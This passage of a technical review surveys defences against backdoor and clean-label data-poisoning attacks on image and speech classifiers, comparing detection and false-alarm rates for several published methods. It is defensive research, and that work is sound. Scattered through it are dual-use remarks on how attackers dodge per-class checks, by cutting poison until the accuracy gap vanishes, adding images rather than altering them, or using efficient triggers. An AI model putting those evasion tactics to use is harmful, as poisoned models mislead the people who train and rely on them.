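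4. Treat these changes as one point per round, with 20 coordinates if there are ten classes, and calculate how far the newest point lies from its nearest neighbours compared with how far they lie from one another.
5. Vote against the new model if this outlier score is higher than the average for recent accepted rounds.

The server discards the new model if enough validators vote against it (five out of ten by default). The previous round's model is an unusually good reference because it has the same design and is only one training round older. Unlike the accuracy gap, the second error rate also shows when a model wrongly assigns more images to a class.

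Andreina and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST with 3,550 clients. The attacker controlled one client and sent an update large enough to replace the shared model with a poisoned one. When the validators looked back over 20 rounds, they caught every poisoned model. They wrongly rejected 2.1% to 2.9% of clean models on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST.

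The miss rates in the paper are mostly multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten poisoned models per setting. Even if the validators caught all ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The results also depended on how many past rounds the validators looked at. With 10 rounds they missed every attack on FEMNIST, and with 30 rounds they missed up to 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

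Voting made a large difference to false alarms. When the server tested models alone, it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean CIFAR-10 models. On FEMNIST, its false-alarm rate rose from zero to 17.9% as its share of the data shrank from 1% to about 0.1%. A false alarm does little harm here, because the server loses only one round of training. But frequent false alarms could slow progress early in training, when the model changes quickly, so the team switched the defence on only after about 500 rounds.

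None of these attacks was clean-label. On CIFAR-10 the attacker trained the model to classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. On FEMNIST the attacker made it classify one whole class as another, which ruins accuracy on that class and should be easy for any per-class check to detect. Both attacks also took place in a single round and caused a sudden change. A client with clean-label poison could shift the errors a little in each of many rounds, and a method that compares each round with the last few might miss this.

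Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, use loss instead of error rates. Their validators measure how much a proposed model lowers the average loss on each class, compared with the previous shared model:

$$I_c = \text{mean over the validator's images of class } c \text{ of } \big[L_{\text{old}}(x) - L_{\text{new}}(x)\big].$$

The server ranks the proposed models by their worst class and keeps the top half, so a model that improves nine classes but harms the tenth ranks low. Loss can also reveal damage before accuracy does, because it rises when the model becomes less confident in an answer that is still correct. Kabir and colleagues designed the method against label flipping, backdoors and attacks that lower overall accuracy. They calculate loss separately for each class partly because honest clients have different mixes of data, which would otherwise make their evaluations hard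 to compare.

### What error rates to expect from the gap

None of the papers cited here reports detection and false-alarm rates for the accuracy gap as a stand-alone test for clean-label attacks. Zeng and colleagues argued that the gap would look suspicious, but they did not build a detector.

The published gaps allow a rough estimate of how often a per-class check would catch each attack, ignoring variation between training runs. Suppose a defender has a clean reference model and 1,000 test images for each of ten classes, and accepts a 5% chance of at least one false alarm across the ten classes. The check would almost always flag a nine-point fall in accuracy, like the one for birds when 70% of the class was poisoned. It would flag only about a quarter of models like those of Yu and colleagues, in which 80% of the planes were poisoned and the gap grew by 2.6 points. The Narcissus attack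 left no gap, so the check would flag its target class in about one model in 200, the same rate as for an unpoisoned class.

In the plane experiment, the defender would do better to compare accuracy on planes directly with the reference model's. It fell by about six points, a drop this comparison would flag about 98% of the time. The gap between planes and the other classes grew by less because accuracy on the other classes also fell. But for the same reason, a direct comparison might flag several classes and leave the defender unsure which one was the target.

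### Arguments for the check

To run a per-class check, the defender tests the model on labelled images and counts the errors in each class. This requires no training data, no access to the model's internals and no guess about what the trigger looks like, so it also works for a model that a company rents and can only query. Most developers already have the test results and only need to break them down by class. Even when nobody has attacked the model, the breakdown can reveal a class that the model has failed to learn.

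Supporters of per-class checks can also argue that the checks limit attackers who know about them. An attacker who uses a simple patch as the trigger may need to poison most of a class, and a defender with a good reference model would notice the accuracy gap. To avoid detection, the attacker has to poison fewer examples and find a more efficient trigger.

That constraint is weaker than it sounds. Efficient triggers are not hard to make. The Checkerboard pattern, for example, needs no photographs and no surrogate model. The constraint also assumes that the attacker alters existing images. An attacker who adds poisoned images instead may be able to use a high poison ratio without lowering accuracy on the class, because the class keeps all its clean images. Dishonest contributors to a public dataset are more likely to be able to add images than to alter other people's.

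### Arguments against it

Backdoors usually leave accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, conclude from this that a defender cannot detect them from overall accuracy on a validation set. Heavy poisoning can noticeably change the accuracy of a single class, but the most efficient clean-label attacks leave per-class accuracy almost unchanged too. Finding no gap in per-class accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that the training data is free of poison.

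Suppose, for illustration, that one dataset in 100 is poisoned and that half of the attackers use enough poison for the check to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Suppose the check also raises a false alarm for 5% of the remaining datasets. Out of 10,000 datasets, it would flag about 42 poisoned ones and 495 clean ones, so an alarm would mean just an 8% chance of poisoning. Without an alarm, the chance would fall only from 1% to 0.6%.

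Mislabelled images can also trigger an alarm. If 10% of the test images labelled "bird" show something else, a model that recognises 94% of real birds will score about 85% on them. This is as low as the score Zeng and colleagues found with 70% of the class poisoned. Only a defender with a reference model could recognise the problem, because that model would show a similar drop on the same images. Labelling mistakes in the training data are harder to rule out, because they affect the suspect model but not the reference model.

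A difference between the training and test data can also lower accuracy on one class. If the training set mostly shows birds on branches and the test set mostly shows birds in flight, accuracy on birds will be low. A reference model helps only if its training photographs have the same bias. Classes with few training examples also tend to have lower accuracy, which varies more between runs.

Finally, an attacker with similar data can train a model on the planned poison, check its accuracy on the target class, and reduce the amount of poison until the gap disappears. Zeng and colleagues in effect recommend this by counting high target-class accuracy as one of the conditions for a successful attack.

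Keeping the test data secret may help a little. Andreina and colleagues tried an attacker who knew their method and adjusted each poisoned model until it passed the test on the attacker's own data. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of three set-ups. When the clients and the server voted together, they missed none, because the attacker could not predict how the model would behave on so many private datasets. However, this secrecy protects against side effects that differ between datasets, whereas a fall in accuracy across a whole class should show up on any representative sample, including the attacker's.

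### Looking for the trigger in the model

Other defences look for the backdoor itself, so they don't depend on damage to the target class. Xiang and colleagues' test relies on one trigger working on many different images. For each image in a small clean set from one class, it finds the smallest change that makes the model misclassify that image, then applies the change to the other images. The change usually fails on them if the model is ordinary, but in a model with a backdoor it may resemble the trigger, which works on nearly all of them.

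The score, called expected transferability, is the average share of other images on which a change also works. For two random images, let $P_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that each image's change works on the other, and $P_{\text{neither}}$ the probability that neither does. If only one of the two changes works, the pair counts as one half, so

$$\text{ET} = P_{\text{both}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{both}} - P_{\text{neither}}).$$

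A score above one half therefore means that changes transfer in both directions more often than in neither. Because this threshold is fixed, the defender needs no reference model.

Xiang and colleagues ran the test against the label-consistent attack on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They added 1,500 poisoned images to the target class's 3,000 clean ones, so a third of the class was poisoned. With 20 clean images per class, the test detected all ten attacks and raised no alarm on ten clean models. The target class kept its 3,000 clean images, so there is no obvious reason to expect an accuracy gap in the attacked models. The test may therefore work where the per-class check would fail, although ten models are a small sample.

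The larger experiments used mostly dirty-label attacks. The test found 136 of 145 backdoors that use faint added patterns, with no false alarms on 145 clean models. It also found 103 of 105 backdoors that use a patch to replace part of the image, with 14 false alarms on the same clean models. The test works best when the trigger is a smaller change than any other that would fool the model on many images. Narcissus strengthens its trigger at attack time, so a much smaller change may cause a misclassification, and the test might not find anything like the trigger.

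*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) attaches a small set of extra weights to a finished model and trains only those weights to recognise one class at a time. The idea is that a backdoored model has already learned a shortcut to the target class, so the extra weights for that class should need to change little, and in a direction that agrees with the existing weights. In tests on dirty-label attacks that poisoned 20% of the training set, the method identified the correct class 86.7% of the time.

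On four CIFAR-10 models with a Narcissus backdoor, it ranked the target class first only once. Three established methods did no better: one succeeded on one of the four models, another on none of the four and the third on neither of the two it was tried on. Arazzi and Nocera then made three more attempts to identify the class:

- They searched for the smallest patch that would make the model choose each class. Every class had a small patch that worked about 96% of the time. The real target ranked sixth of ten on one network and ninth on another.
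- They looked for classes in which the extra weights agreed unusually little, as well as unusually much, with the existing ones. The Narcissus target then always made the top three but was never first. On one dirty-label attack, the share of correct first choices fell from 86% to 29%, and a clean model produced a stronger outlier than the real backdoor did.
- They repeated the measurement with different sets of artificial images to see whether the signal was stable. On one network it changed from −1.02 to +0.74 to −0.57, so the average was close to zero.

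The paper nevertheless reports a way to recover the target. When two versions of the test give different results, the method shortlists classes, and the shortlist included the real target for three of the four models. The method then tries to remove a backdoor from each shortlisted class and keeps the change that stops the attack. On one network, removing the real target's backdoor lowered attack success by 54 points, while removing the others had no effect. But the paper assumes that the defender doesn't know the trigger, and it is unclear how such a defender would measure attack success.

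The method also raised false alarms on 12 of 48 clean models. The rate was 41.7% for datasets with ten classes and 8.3% for those with more. The unnecessary repairs reduced accuracy by 2.7 points on average.

### Looking for the poison in the training data

A defender who has the training set can search for the altered examples directly. CCA-UD, a method from Guo and colleagues, groups the examples in each class by the similarity of their internal features in the trained model. For each group, it calculates how the average features differ from those of clean examples of the same class, and adds that difference to the features of clean examples from other classes. If the model then assigns most of those examples to the class under inspection, the difference probably contains the trigger, and the defender treats the whole group as poisoned.

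In clean-label attacks on MNIST with a small patch, the method caught 96.6% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the clean ones in the target class. On Fashion-MNIST, with a ramp trigger, the figures were 100% and 5.3%. When only 6.9% of an MNIST class was poisoned, the method still caught 95.2% of the poisoned images. Guo and colleagues included only successful attacks, and on MNIST the attacks succeeded for three to five of the ten possible target classes at each poisoning ratio.

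The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each image, so the method flags thousands of images in a large dataset even if nobody has poisoned it. At the 6.9% ratio, it would flag about 300 clean images in every MNIST class, plus roughly 400 poisoned ones in the target class. The target class would still stand out, with more than twice as many flagged images as any other class.

Two older methods scored slightly higher than CCA-UD on the clean-label MNIST attack, although Guo and colleagues describe CCA-UD, their own method, as always better than its competitors. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. CCA-UD scored 0.981, and the older methods scored 0.984 and 0.990. On Fashion-MNIST, CCA-UD was clearly the best. The CIFAR-10 tests used only dirty-label attacks, so it is uncertain how well CCA-UD would find clean-label poison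 in more varied photographs.

Defences that group the data and look for wrong labels work less well against clean-label attacks. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) sort recordings of spoken commands into 1,000 groups by sound, without using the labels, and discard every recording whose label differs from the most common one in its group. Against a dirty-label attack, this removed 99.7% of the poisoned recordings and 5.5% of the clean ones, and attack success fell from 99.75% to 0.25%. They did not test clean-label attacks. A correctly labelled recording of "left" with a quiet clap would probably land among other recordings of "left", where its label would match.

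| Method | What the defender needs | Clean-label attacks tested | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | Labelled clean test images, preferably a reference model | No published detector test | Unknown | Unknown |
| BaFFLe (Andreina and colleagues) | Earlier versions of the model, labelled data from many clients | None | n/a | Up to 2.9% of clean models with clients voting over 20 rounds |
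| Expected transferability (Xiang and colleagues) | The model, about 20 clean images per class | Label-consistent, a third of the class poisoned | 10 of 10 models | 0 of 10 clean models |
| CCA-UD (Guo and colleagues) | Training set, model internals, a few clean examples per class | Patch on MNIST, ramp on Fashion-MNIST | 96.6% and 100% of poisoned images | About 5% of clean images |
| Speech clustering (Thebaud and colleagues) | Training set | None | n/a | About 5.5% of clean recordings |
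| *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera) | Model weights, a small clean set | Narcissus | Target ranked first in 1 of 4 models | 12 of 48 clean models |

The results are not directly comparable because each team chose its own attacks. The two methods with good clean-label results were tested against triggers unrelated to the target class, while the one that did badly was tested against Narcissus, whose trigger resembles the class.

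### After an alarm

After ruling out an unlucky test set or training run, a defender should sort the flagged class's training images by contributor and date, and check whether one source supplied an unusually large share. This is more useful than inspecting the images one by one, which may not help because their labels are correct and the trigger can be very faint.

Averaging the images can also expose a trigger that is always in the same place. If 70% of the birds contain a pattern that brightens certain pixels by 16 levels, the average bird image is about 11 levels brighter there. With 5,000 training images and 1,000 trusted ones for comparison, chance differences would typically be about 2 levels. This method fails for Narcissus because 25 images altered by the same amount would change the average by less than 0.1 levels.

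The defender can also measure expected transferability for the flagged class, using only a few clean images. This measure doesn't depend on accuracy, so a high score would be separate evidence of a backdoor. If the training set is available, CCA-UD can pick out the suspect images.

The next step is to retrain without the suspect images, but the gap may not close even if those images were poisoned. When Huang and colleagues deleted altered images, accuracy did not recover, because the model had only the remaining clean images to learn from.

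The important measure is how much accuracy falls after the deletion. Deleting 3,500 ordinary images from a class of 5,000 should lower its accuracy by roughly seven or eight points. If accuracy hardly changes, the model had learned almost nothing from the deleted images, as one would expect of poison. If accuracy rises, the images were probably misleading the model. The defender would normally have to replace the suspect images with trusted ones to close the gap.

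A closed gap does not mean the backdoor is gone either. In the speech experiments, filtering left about 75 of 5,407 poisoned recordings when the trigger was a piece of music, and the attack still succeeded 21% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary recordings stayed about the same regardless of how many poisoned ones remained. In a clean-label attack, 25 leftover images would do little with an ordinary patch as the trigger, but could be enough for a working backdoor with the Narcissus trigger.

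Thebaud and colleagues also tried filtering only the class with the most suspicious recordings. This usually spared clean data, but in one test it picked the wrong class, and the attack still succeeded 97.5% of the time. If the evidence points to one contributor, it is safer to discard everything that contributor supplied, in every class.

A defender who cannot retrain the model can try to repair it. When Arazzi and Nocera knew the target class, they lowered Narcissus's success rate on a ResNet-18 from nearly 100% to 0.5%, while accuracy fell by four points. When they didn't know it, they tried to repair all ten classes at once. Accuracy on the ResNet-18 then fell by 22 points, and on another network the attack still worked every time.
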